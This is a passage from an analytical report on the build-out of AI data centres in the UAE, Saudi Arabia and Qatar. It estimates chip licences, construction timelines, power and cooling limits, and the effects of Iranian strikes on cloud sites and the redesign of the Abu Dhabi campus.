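| Stargate UAE, within the campus | G42 | Nvidia | 1,000 MW (200 MW built) | Up to 35,000 for G42 | First batch reached the UAE in May 2026; number unknown | 0 MW | November 2026 |
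| Khazna, Ajman | Khazna | Unknown | 100 MW | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | December 2026 |
| Microsoft in the UAE | Microsoft (chips) | Nvidia | 200 MW expansion | Equivalent of 81,900 A100s | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | Roughly 9–18 MW, estimated | November 2025 |
| Humain, overall target | Public Investment Fund | Several | 6,600 MW | Up to 35,000 from Nvidia; others unknown | Unknown | Unknown | November 2026 |
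| Humain–Nvidia programme | Humain | Nvidia | Up to 84 MW | Share of the 35,000 unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October 2026 |
| Humain–xAI | Unknown | Nvidia | More than 500 MW | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | November 2025 |
| Humain–AMD | Humain | AMD | 500 MW, later up to 1,000 MW | Unknown | Some; number unknown | Some; size unknown | August 2026 |
| Humain–Qualcomm | Humain | Qualcomm | 200 MW | Unknown | 1,024 of an older model | Unknown | March 2026 |
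| Humain–Amazon, Riyadh | Unknown | Nvidia and Amazon | Unknown (up to 150,000 chips) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | November 2025 |
| Humain, Al-Saad | Humain | Unknown | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | Unknown | None | 0 MW | October 2026 |
| Humain, Neom | Humain | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October 2026 |
| Qatar | Qai and American companies | Unknown | Unknown | Up to 300,000 | Unknown | Unknown | November 2026 |

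### The Abu Dhabi campus

G42 is paying for the buildings at Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will run the data centre, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Ownership of the chips is less clear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user, but adds that G42, Oracle or both may be able to buy the 100,000 chips a year in the reported export terms. Ownership will matter after April 2027, because G42's approval to import chips without a licence expires then, while Oracle's has no end date.

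The U.S. Department of Commerce says the campus's computing is reserved for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". Most Emirati organisations would therefore use it as customers of those companies. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced AI models, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 has also agreed to let American officials see who uses its clusters. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told Congress in February 2026 that this would give them "total transparency", according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

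Only the first gigawatt of the campus has a named main user, and when the partners announced the project in May 2025, they had not settled the plans beyond the first 200 megawatts. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm about joining the campus, but none of them appears to have announced a building there. The other 4 gigawatts are still largely an ambition, and the war with Iran has already led planners to consider spreading them across the country. For comparison, the largest AI site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

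Stargate UAE will probably cost more than the $30 billion Reuters reports. Epoch estimates $38 billion, and Jensen Huang's figure for a gigawatt of Rubin systems was $60 billion. Epoch projects computing power equal to 253,000 H100s for the first 200 megawatts and about 1.77 million for the remaining 800 megawatts. That is 75 percent more computing per megawatt, which implies newer chips in the later buildings.

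### Whether the first 200 megawatts are running

The first two buildings are probably not running AI work yet. Telecompaper reports that the site is now entering commissioning, the testing stage. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026), published on 9 December, gives the same status. Neither report mentions installed chips.

Epoch listed the site at 0 megawatts on 18 November and expected both buildings to be operating by 1 December. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so neither the capacity nor the date comes from direct observation. The image showed two partly built structures and no clear sign of others.

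Al Otaiba (2026), in *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo*, announced on 8 May that a first batch of the chips had arrived in the UAE and more were on the way, but gave no number. The South China Morning Post identified them as Blackwell Ultra, the chip family in GB300 systems. Al Otaiba linked the shipment to the campus, but the campus buildings took another seven months to finish, so G42 may have stored the chips or installed them elsewhere. Khazna already runs 30 data centres in the UAE, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi*.

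Filling 200 megawatts would take about 93,000 to 105,000 GB300s. G42's published licence covers 35,000, about a third of that. The July rule allows G42, OpenAI and Oracle to import more until April, so licensing need not prevent G42 from getting the rest.

OpenAI's first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, gives some idea of how long installation takes. Oracle began delivering racks there in June 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building, with about 50,000 GB200s and 103 megawatts of power, was fully operational by late September, and the second by late December. If installation in Abu Dhabi began in December 2026 and went at the same pace, the first 100 megawatts would be running around March 2027 and all 200 around June. Installation could finish sooner if crews fill both buildings at once or have already installed some racks.

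The schedule has slipped by only a few months so far. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised that 200 megawatts would go live in 2026. In December 2025, when more than 5,000 people were working on the site, Mubadala's head, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, told a conference that the first phase would be completed in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026, the site was expected to open before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Finishing the buildings in December would be a respectable result in a year when Iran was firing missiles at the country, though OpenAI's target was for working computers.

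### Ajman and Microsoft

Khazna's other large AI project is a 100-megawatt, liquid-cooled data centre in Ajman, an emirate north of Dubai. The company announced it in October 2024. Epoch found that it had been delayed by more than a year, to December 2026, and MEED reports that Khazna is preparing to hand it over. Its future user and chip type are unknown.

Microsoft's accelerators are the best documented in the Gulf. By November 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, under licences from the Biden administration. Unlike the campus, this capacity is already in use. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft uses it to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own.

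Microsoft's computing capacity is also small, at about 6,800 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia rates its eight-chip servers at 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and 6.5 kilowatts with A100s, so that capacity would draw about 9 megawatts if it came entirely from H100s and 18 if it came entirely from A100s. The further shipments that Washington approved in 2025, about 7,500 GB300s, would add 14 to 16 megawatts.

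Microsoft and G42 have also announced a 200-megawatt expansion, part of Microsoft's $15.2 billion plan for the UAE. LexisNexis' *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 MW data centre capacity expansion in the UAE* says that Khazna will build it and that the first part should come online before the end of 2026. The companies did not give a location, so some of the 200 megawatts could be at Ajman or on the campus, and adding the three projects together could count the same capacity twice. The chips Microsoft is known to have, or to have approval for, would fill at most about a sixth of the expansion, but the company can now import the rest without licences.

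### Humain's targets and its Nvidia chips

Chavez gives Humain's 2030 target as 6.6 gigawatts, while Bridgemena's *HUMAIN and NVIDIA Forge Strategic Partnership to Build AI Factories* gives 1.9 gigawatts. The larger figure is probably for a later date. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) mentions only potential capacity of several gigawatts. Even 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 would be a very fast build for a company that launched in May 2025.

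Humain's plans with Nvidia have changed several times. In May 2025 Nvidia announced up to 500 megawatts over five years, with several hundred thousand chips and a first phase of 18,000 GB300s. In November 2025 Humain raised the number of chips to as many as 600,000 over three years. That total included sites in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*, although press reports often describe it as a planned Saudi purchase. If all 600,000 were GB300s, they would need 1.1 to 1.3 gigawatts of IT power.

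The October 2026 programme covers about 27,000 chips, or 4.5 percent of 600,000. Hancock reports that it starts in the fourth quarter of 2026, with large deployments from mid-2027. EconoTimes reports that the first systems will use Blackwell Ultra chips and the 2027 systems will use Rubin.

Humain may not have abandoned the larger plan, because the October programme covers only Saudi Arabia and may be one of several. But one of the three years has passed, and to reach 600,000 chips by November 2028, Humain would have to deploy another 573,000 in two years. That is about 24,000 a month, almost as many as in the entire October programme.

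The plan with Elon Musk's xAI is more ambitious but has made less visible progress. Humain's announcement, *HUMAIN expands strategic partnership with NVIDIA*, describes a network of Saudi data centres built around a site of more than 500 megawatts, where xAI would train future versions of its Grok model and serve users. The first cluster would use the 18,000 GB300s from the May 2025 plan, which would need only 34 to 39 megawatts, or 7 to 8 percent of the site's capacity. Neither company appears to have announced a construction milestone since.

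Humain's licence may also be too small for both projects. If the 27,000 chips in the October programme come on top of the 18,000 for xAI, the total is 45,000, but the published approval covers 35,000. The Rubin systems could need separate approval because the 2025 licence is for Blackwell chips.

### AMD, Qualcomm and Amazon in Saudi Arabia

Humain's clearest success so far is with AMD. On 31 August 2026, Humain, AMD and Cisco announced that AMD MI355X accelerators were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Fortune (2025) describes the original agreement as $10 billion for 500 megawatts within five years, and the partners have since mentioned up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. The number of chips in service is unknown, so the installation could range from a few racks to tens of megawatts.

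Qualcomm agreed to supply Humain with 200 megawatts of its AI200 and AI250 chips, starting in 2026. MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026) reported in March that Humain was installing Qualcomm racks, but that they held 1,024 of the older AI100 chips. The first customer was the software company Adobe. A thousand small inference chips would use well under 1 megawatt, so this installation is best seen as a trial of the larger order.

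Amazon's plan has a published chip count but no power figure. Amazon would provide and manage up to 150,000 accelerators, including GB300s and its own Trainium chips, according to its *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025). The site is in Riyadh, and MEA Tech Watch gives its cost as $5 billion. That is about $33,000 per accelerator, less than the roughly $40,000 Epoch gives for the processor alone in a GB300 system, without servers or a building. Either most of the chips are cheaper Trainiums, or the $5 billion covers only the first part of the project.

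Amazon also plans an ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Combs (2026) wrote in late August, in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*, that the region was ready to launch before the end of the year. Its launch would not mean that the AI site was running.

### Humain's buildings, customers and money

Humain has secured plenty of land, but outsiders can confirm few working buildings. In March 2026 MEA Tech Watch reported 211 plots for future expansion, a joint venture of up to 1 gigawatt with the telecoms group STC, and two sites under construction in Riyadh and Dammam. Each site was to open with 100 megawatts between April and June, but their current status is unknown. The AMD accelerators may be in one of them, in which case at least part of it opened by the end of August.

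Another Riyadh site, Al-Saad, was still at the tender stage in October. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion for 100 megawatts, with an option to double the capacity. That is $10 million per megawatt, about a quarter of Epoch's figure of $38 million for a complete AI data centre, so most of the spending would come later, on chips and servers. If Humain signed a contract in early 2027 and construction took 18 months, as Khazna's did in Abu Dhabi, Al-Saad would be ready in the second half of 2028.

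Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, became the first customer for a planned campus at Neom, the new city on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). In the October Nvidia programme, an unnamed American company will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, The National reports. That leaves 34 megawatts, or around 11,000 chips, for other customers.

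Humain's recent borrowing is modest compared with its targets. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports two loans from Infra, the state's National Infrastructure Fund. Nexithon Technologies gives the breakdown:

- **Up to $293 million for chips**, covering about 25 megawatts of IT power.
- **Up to $373 million for grid connections**, including substations and transmission lines, sized for up to 1 gigawatt.

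Twenty-five megawatts of GB300s would cost roughly $460 million to $530 million at Epoch's price, so Humain would need other funding for about 40 percent of the chips unless it chose cheaper ones. The two loans use just over half of the financing outlined in a non-binding framework that Humain and Infra signed in January 2026.

Humain is also looking for an initial $2.5 billion from investors and preparing to sell shares to the public, though it has not set a date or an amount. At Epoch's $38 million per megawatt, $2.5 billion would pay for 66 megawatts, and the full 6.6 gigawatts would cost about $250 billion. The Public Investment Fund could provide far more than Humain has raised so far, but spending on that scale would compete with the kingdom's other projects for money. Customers such as Amazon and xAI would presumably pay for some of their own chips.

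### Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain

Qatar has permission for 300,000 chips, far more than it is known to have. They would need 570 to 645 megawatts of IT power if they were all GB300s. The agreement dates only from November 2026. The only Qatari accelerators whose status is public are those that Qai and MEEZA were installing in October, and their number is unknown. The size of Microsoft's planned cloud region in Kuwait is also unknown. In Bahrain, an Iranian attack damaged one of Amazon's data centres in March 2026, and the company's services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

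### How much of the announced power is running

The 5-gigawatt campus, Ajman, Microsoft's expansion and Humain's 6.6-gigawatt target add up to 11.9 gigawatts. Of the capacity already running, only Microsoft's is described in enough detail to estimate. It is 9 to 18 megawatts, or about 0.1 percent of the total. The real share is higher, because the AMD installation is also running and Microsoft has probably received more chips since November 2025.

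Published licences give a higher estimate. If G42 and Humain had each installed all 35,000 of their GB300s, and Microsoft had installed everything it was licensed to import by November 2025, the chips would together use 156 to 185 megawatts, or about 1.5 percent of the announced power. The AMD system would have to use around 100 megawatts to add another percentage point. That is a fifth of AMD's original five-year plan, which seems unlikely for a first installation whose owners did not publish its size.

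Long-term targets make the Gulf look worse than its actual projects do. Leaving out the last 4 gigawatts of the campus and Humain's overall target, and counting only deals with both a named partner or site and a published size, gives about 2.6 gigawatts:

1,000 (Stargate UAE) + 100 (Ajman) + 200 (Microsoft) + 500 (xAI) + 500 (AMD) + 200 (Qualcomm) + 84 (Nvidia) = 2,584 megawatts

On that basis, the generous estimate of running power is 6 to 7 percent, and Khazna's 300 megawatts of finished buildings in Abu Dhabi and Ajman are about 12 percent. If those buildings fill up during 2027, the Gulf's working AI capacity will grow several times over, even if no other project advances.

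### The pace compared with American sites

Stargate UAE is well behind xAI's Colossus 2, the fastest American project that began in the same year. Land clearing for Colossus 2 started in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it had 239 megawatts running by October, less than eight months later, and 946 megawatts by June 2026. In Abu Dhabi, land clearing started in June 2025, and the first two buildings were entering commissioning 18 months later. xAI saved some time by using an existing building, and it put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get permission for them sooner.

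Oracle and OpenAI's project in Shackelford County, Texas, is a more typical American site, and its pace is much closer to Abu Dhabi's. It began in August 2025 and had no power running 11 months later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Abilene started a year before either, in May 2024, and took about 19 months to get 206 megawatts running. If installation in Abu Dhabi takes three to six months, Stargate UAE will take two to five months longer than Abilene to reach the same size.

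The Abilene and Stargate UAE projects differ more after the first 200 megawatts. By month 16 at Abilene, the builders had roofed the fourth building and were working on a 1-gigawatt substation. This work let the site grow to an estimated 824 megawatts by month 29. At Stargate UAE, Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase in month 18.

Epoch's median date of January 2028 for the full gigawatt in Abu Dhabi therefore looks too early. Its most optimistic schedule had eight more buildings starting together in December 2025, and the median allowed a few months of delay between them. If most of these buildings start in early 2027 and take 18 months each, the last would be ready in the second half of 2028. That fits G42's October 2025 estimate of about three years, reported in The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Work on some of the buildings may have begun since Epoch's last image,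 which would bring the date forward.

These power figures are approximate. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, but an error of that size wouldn't change the comparison with Colossus 2.

### What has held the projects up

In the UAE, licences were the main obstacle in 2025 and construction in 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that the first US approvals under the new partnership covered other American-linked data centres but not G42, which was building the main project. G42 was approved in November 2025 and received its first chips about six months later. By July 2026 it could import more without individual licences. The buildings weren't ready until December, so getting those chips earlier would not have opened the campus any sooner.

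Chip supply could be the next obstacle. The first two buildings need around 100,000 GB300s while Nvidia is short of memory and packaging, and G42 has not published a delivery schedule. A shortage of power or cooling could also delay the opening, since such faults show up during commissioning.

Saudi Arabia's problems are more varied. Humain had to wait for the same November 2025 approval, and still needs licences that its Emirati rivals don't. It hasn't yet hired a builder at Al-Saad. The larger Infra loan pays for a grid 40 times the size of the chip purchase in the smaller one, which suggests that electrical connections are a concern too. Finance and customers are probably linked, since lenders are more willing to pay for chips when someone has agreed to rent them. Humain announced the first customer for its Neom campus only in October 2026.

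American developers face some of the same problems. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, an April 2026 review of seven US sites, lists finance, equipment and local opposition as the main risks, and notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene. Local opposition is much less of a threat in Abu Dhabi, where the state backs the developer. But if OpenAI changed its plans there, G42 would have to find another approved user for the largest AI buildings in the Gulf.

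## Electricity, cooling and war as limits on Gulf sites

A Gulf company with an export licence still needs a powered, cooled building for its chips. Paul Bloch co-founded DDN, a data-storage company that sells to G42. He told Semafor in May 2026 that Emirati AI projects were waiting for suitable data centres, power, expertise and GPUs all at once. He also said that a large build that cost $100 million five months earlier now cost $200 million to $250 million. His figures probably overstate the rise for a whole site, because DDN sells storage and memory prices have risen unusually fast.

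### Electricity

At full capacity, the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could use power equal to a quarter of current UAE demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Running at 5 gigawatts all year, it would use 44 terawatt-hours, which implies national demand of around 175 terawatt-hours, or an average of 20 gigawatts. At the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity, the campus's share would be 15 to 20 percent. If the 5 gigawatts covers only IT power, the whole site would draw 6 to 7 gigawatts at full load, or 30 to 35 percent of current demand.

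SemiAnalysis expects the campus to use solar, gas and nuclear power. The UAE's one nuclear plant, Barakah, has four reactors with a combined capacity of 5.6 gigawatts and produces about 40 terawatt-hours a year, slightly less than the full campus would use. Karen Young of Columbia University told MEED that the country's early investment in nuclear power was "proving a major advantage in the AI race". But homes and businesses already use Barakah's output, so if G42 signed a contract for nuclear electricity, other customers would need more electricity from other sources.

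Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable-energy company, is building a solar project meant to deliver 1 gigawatt day and night from 2027. It needs 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries. Running the whole campus this way would take five such projects, with 26 gigawatts of panels.

Most of the other large additions are gas plants. Taweelah C, a 2.6-gigawatt plant in Abu Dhabi, secured its $2.1 billion of financing in November 2026 (Enerdata, *2.6 GW Taweelah C gas-fired power project (UAE) reaches financial close*, 2026). Construction should take 32 months (Zawya, *Chinese group bags $1.7bln EPC contract for 2.6GW Taweelah C IPP*), and commercial operation is due to start in 2029 (Zawya, *TAQA-led consortium awarded 2.6GW Taweelah C IPP in Abu Dhabi*). Khazna finished its first two campus buildings in about 18 months, so a data centre ordered on the same day as a gas plant would be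 ready more than a year earlier.

Taweelah C's owners chose Siemens Energy in June 2026 to supply the plant's turbines, about three years before it will begin operating (Mishra, 2026, *Siemens Energy chosen for 2.6GW Taweelah C turbine supply*). Utilities now book turbines early. EtihadWE, which serves the northern emirates, signed a reservation agreement in September for another 2.6-gigawatt plant (MEED, 2026, *EtihadWE reserves turbines for 2.6GW Ajman plant*). Together the two plants could run a 5-gigawatt campus, but the campus would have to compete with other customers for their output. Abu Dhabi expects its electricity demand to double by 2050 and its installed capacity to reach 50 gigawatts (Rahman, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s power demand to double by 2050 amid rapid economic expansion*).

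A site also needs a grid connection, and large transformers commonly take two years or more to arrive. An opinion article in the energy weekly MEES warned Saudi planners that AI campuses in congested parts of the grid would require expensive and slow upgrades. It recommended building where the grid has spare capacity and signing contracts that oblige data centres to cut part of their consumption when power is short. An operator could more easily pause a training run on a hot afternoon than turn away paying customers.

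Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating power on site. xAI is spending $2.8 billion on gas turbines for this reason, according to The Next Web's *The Gulf was supposed to power the AI boom*.

The price of electricity matters less than its availability. The Next Web puts the prewar price of industrial power in the Gulf at about $0.11 per kilowatt-hour, against $0.25 to $0.40 in parts of Europe. At $0.11, electricity for a site that draws a steady gigawatt would cost about $960 million a year. Epoch AI's figure for construction is $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year when spread over five years, so doubling the electricity price would raise the combined cost of construction and electricity by only 11 percent. American industrial users often pay less than $0.11, so the Gulf's advantage over the United States is mainly how quickly it can provide power.

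Some forecasters expect much less demand than the announcements imply. *The gigawatt bubble*, by PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, forecasts that Gulf data-centre capacity of all kinds will grow from 1 gigawatt to 4 gigawatts or more in five years and use 3 to 5 percent of the region's electricity in 2030. Announced AI projects alone total nearly 12 gigawatts. Strategy& also warns that utilities could build power stations for data centres that never open.

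### Cooling in desert heat

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The cheapest way to remove it is to pump warm water from the racks through outdoor radiators with fans. The water can't get colder than the air, and in practice stays several degrees warmer. Nvidia designed its Rubin racks to accept water at up to 45°C, which makes this method workable for much of the year in Abu Dhabi. Summer afternoons there often pass 40°C and can reach the high forties. The operator then has to evaporate water or use chillers, which work like large air conditioners.

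Chillers raise the overhead factor, the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. If electrical losses equal 7 percent of IT power, fans and pumps might add 8 percent on a mild day, for a factor of 1.15. On a very hot day, a chiller might remove only 3 to 4 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, which adds 25 to 33 percent. With the same electrical losses and 5 percent for pumps, the factor is 1.37 to 1.45.

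With a fixed 1-gigawatt connection, the operator could therefore run 870 megawatts of computers (about 400,000 GB300s) on the mild day and 690 to 730 megawatts (about 320,000 to 340,000) on the hot one. The extra demand also comes when air-conditioning use across the country peaks, so the utility has to plan for the hot-day figure.

Evaporative cooling saves most of that electricity but uses water. A megawatt-hour of heat is 3,600 megajoules, and evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing that heat takes about 1,500 litres. Cooling one gigawatt of IT equipment this way would evaporate about 36,000 cubic metres a day. Flushing out the salt left behind would bring the total to about 45,000.

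The UAE can supply that much water. The Taweelah desalination plant can produce about 900,000 cubic metres a day, so a gigawatt of computing would take 5 percent of its output and the full campus a quarter. At 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, desalinating the water for one gigawatt would use less than 7 megawatts, far less than the chillers use. Cooling raises the cost of a desert site and reduces the number of chips a given grid connection can power, but it is unlikely to stop a project. However, heavy use of desalinated water would give Iran another way to disable a site without hitting it, by cutting off its water supply.

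### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. RUSI, a British defence institute, calls the attack the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure. Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, reported structural damage, water damage from firefighting and disrupted power. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments.

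Amazon's early estimates of the repair time were far too short. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a status log from a database company that uses AWS, recorded on 2 March that Amazon expected recovery to take at least a day. A second incident disrupted AWS in Bahrain later that month, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). By 1 April, customers there could not run their systems or move them elsewhere. On 30 April, Amazon said that recovery would take several months.

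In July Iran said it had fired missiles at Amazon's Bahrain sites, and satellite images showed damage to two of them (Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain facilities or to one of its three UAE zones (Dalatey, 2026, *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*). Customers who had kept data only in the lost UAE zone could not get it back. Most customers had already restored operations in other regions, and Amazon was replacing the damaged equipment (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

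Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that one can take over if another fails. Iran damaged several zones at once, and the standard backup arrangements failed, according to Christian's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (2026). The research firm DC Byte's conclusion in mid-March that the attacks had revealed no systemic weakness now looks wrong. Still, DC Byte found that only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centres had been affected and that operators had rerouted the major workloads, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

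An AI campus would be a more expensive loss than an ordinary cloud site. One of the Abu Dhabi buildings could hold 50,000 GB300s, worth $2 billion in total. Analysts usually put the price of a Shahed drone in the tens of thousands of dollars, about the same as one GB300. The owner would also have to wait in Nvidia's queue again for replacements.

### Iran's threat and the redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

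In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the supposed site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Iran has attacked the base during the war (Reuters, in The Straits Times).

Keeping military work off the campus might not protect it. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the Amazon sites did any work for the American or Israeli military. It suggests Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. Attacking a flagship project with OpenAI would serve both purposes.

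Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Reuters spoke to six people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the single 10-square-mile campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase would continue at the original site with some added protection. Officials were considering putting some later buildings underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat but has mountains in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Sources also described missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

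G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that details were under continuous review for security and resilience. This is compatible with the Reuters account, because the first phase hasn't moved and the other 4 gigawatts never had a firm design. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect costs and schedules.

The main danger of concentrating computing on one large campus is a hit on something the buildings share, such as a substation, since a single drone would otherwise damage one building and leave dozens standing. Separate sites remove that weakness, but each needs its own grid connection, guards and air defences, and interceptors were already scarce during the war. Smaller sites could, however, go where the grid has spare capacity, which might bring some into service sooner.

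### How dispersal affects training and inference

Inference suits a dispersed network because each site can keep its own copy of a model and answer requests independently. A signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to travel 250 kilometres of optical cable, roughly the distance from the campus to Fujairah, a delay no user would notice. If an attack disabled one of five equal sites, the operator would lose a fifth of its capacity but could send users to the other four, provided it had already copied the users' data there.

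Training is harder to spread across sites because the chips must keep exchanging results. A pair of optical fibres carrying 20 trillion bits a second could handle less traffic than three GB300s can send inside a rack. Developers therefore can't treat distant sites as one large machine.

They can put a complete copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different data and combine the changes after every step:

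Exchange time = size of the changes ÷ speed of the link

For a model with 1 trillion parameters, each site has to send 2 trillion bytes, or 2 bytes for the change to each parameter. That takes 0.8 seconds over the fibre pair but 40 seconds over an ordinary link of 400 billion bits a second. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a 0.8-second delay is tolerable, but a 40-second delay would leave the chips idle most of the time. Developers can also combine changes less often, which reduces the traffic but may make the model worse.

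Joint training is also easier to interrupt. If each of five sites had an independent 5 percent chance of an outage in a given month, the chance of at least one outage would be 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵). Every outage would force the developer to pause or continue with fewer chips.

These problems affect only the largest training runs. Cunningham estimates that half the chips in a 200-megawatt site could in theory train a model the size of Kimi K3 in five days. The UAE could still train its own national models at one site, but it would be a less attractive place for OpenAI to train a model that needs several gigawatts at once.

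Dispersal within the UAE may not be enough for some customers. Amazon told its customers to move out of the region. RUSI points out that this undermines the case for keeping data within national borders, which is a large part of what Gulf governments want from sovereign AI. Semafor reports that G42 has four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE, which already gives it a partial alternative.

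### Insurance, building costs and tenants

Insuring $100 million of property in the Middle East against war cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by April 2026, according to the insurance broker Aon (Hoffman 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). Aon thought it could arrange at most about $100 million of cover for a single data centre, down from $3 billion. At Epoch's construction cost, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be worth $7.6 billion when full of chips, so the maximum policy would cover just over 1 percent of their value. These prices date from early in the war and may have changed.

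A private developer that borrows from banks usually needs full insurance, but G42 can do without it if the Emirati state is willing to bear the loss. Spreading data centres across more sites might make them easier to insure, because insurers dislike having many valuable properties exposed to the same event. Rosanes (2026) reports in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* that the broker Howden has found war and other risks building up around data centres in ways that separate policies miss.

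Basic protection is affordable. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Bloomberg that walls and shielding for servers add 5 to 7 percent to costs, or at most $2.7 billion for a one-gigawatt site costing $38 billion. Underground construction costs much more, at over $2,000 per square foot in the United States. OpenAI's first two buildings in Abilene have almost a million square feet for about 200 megawatts, so building the same space underground would cost around $2 billion, about a quarter of the price of a complete 200-megawatt site.

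Construction could also take longer. A G42 executive told Semafor that the war was deterring skilled workers from coming to the UAE. The Next Web reported that the Strait of Hormuz was still closed in late May. Accelerators arrive by air, but heavy equipment such as turbines, transformers and chillers usually comes by sea, and Abu Dhabi's main ports lie inside the strait.

The evidence on tenants is mixed. Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in demand, but it is looking for tenants and has an interest in saying so. Pure Data Centre Group paused investment decisions in the region. Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while some international ones preferred to wait. Amazon has continued to invest despite its losses, and plans to offer up to 50 megawatts in Saudi Arabia's first "AI Zone" by 2028. Fifty megawatts is enough for about 25,000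 GB300s, a sixth of the 150,000 accelerators in Amazon's earlier agreement with Humain, but it may be only a first stage.

OpenAI matters most to Abu Dhabi. It has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites, and the Emirati campus has reportedly dropped the Stargate name for its first phase, but the company says it is making good progress in the UAE. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, warned that the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers" without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies.

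### Which limit binds at each size

Chips are still the tightest limit on the 200-megawatt first phase. With cooling and losses, it needs 240 to 280 megawatts, little more than 1 percent of average UAE demand, and both buildings are complete. G42 and its partners no longer need individual licences, but they still have to obtain and install about 100,000 GB300s during a shortage. A direct hit that did as much damage as Amazon suffered would probably delay the first phase more than any chip shortage.

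At 1 gigawatt, buildings and grid connections are likely to take longer than chip deliveries. Nvidia expects chip supply to remain tight only until about early 2028, but the remaining 800 megawatts of the first cluster will probably not be ready before the second half of that year. Taweelah C won't be running by then, so the site would depend on existing plants and new solar power. The UAE could probably power the site this way for most of the year, though summer afternoons would be the hardest. If OpenAI withdrew, finding another tenant could take longer than either construction or chip deliveries.

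Electricity is the tightest physical limit on a 5-gigawatt site. If G42 bought a gigawatt's worth of chips each year for five years, each year's purchase would be about 7 percent of Nvidia's current annual output. Powering the site would require the equivalent of two or three plants the size of Taweelah C, each of which takes nearly three years to build, on top of the capacity needed for the country's other growth. Full operation before the early 2030s therefore looks unlikely. The state can pay for the power stations, but if the war continues, a lack of tenants could stop the expansion before a lack of power does, because American companies may not want to rent that much capacity within range of Iranian missiles.

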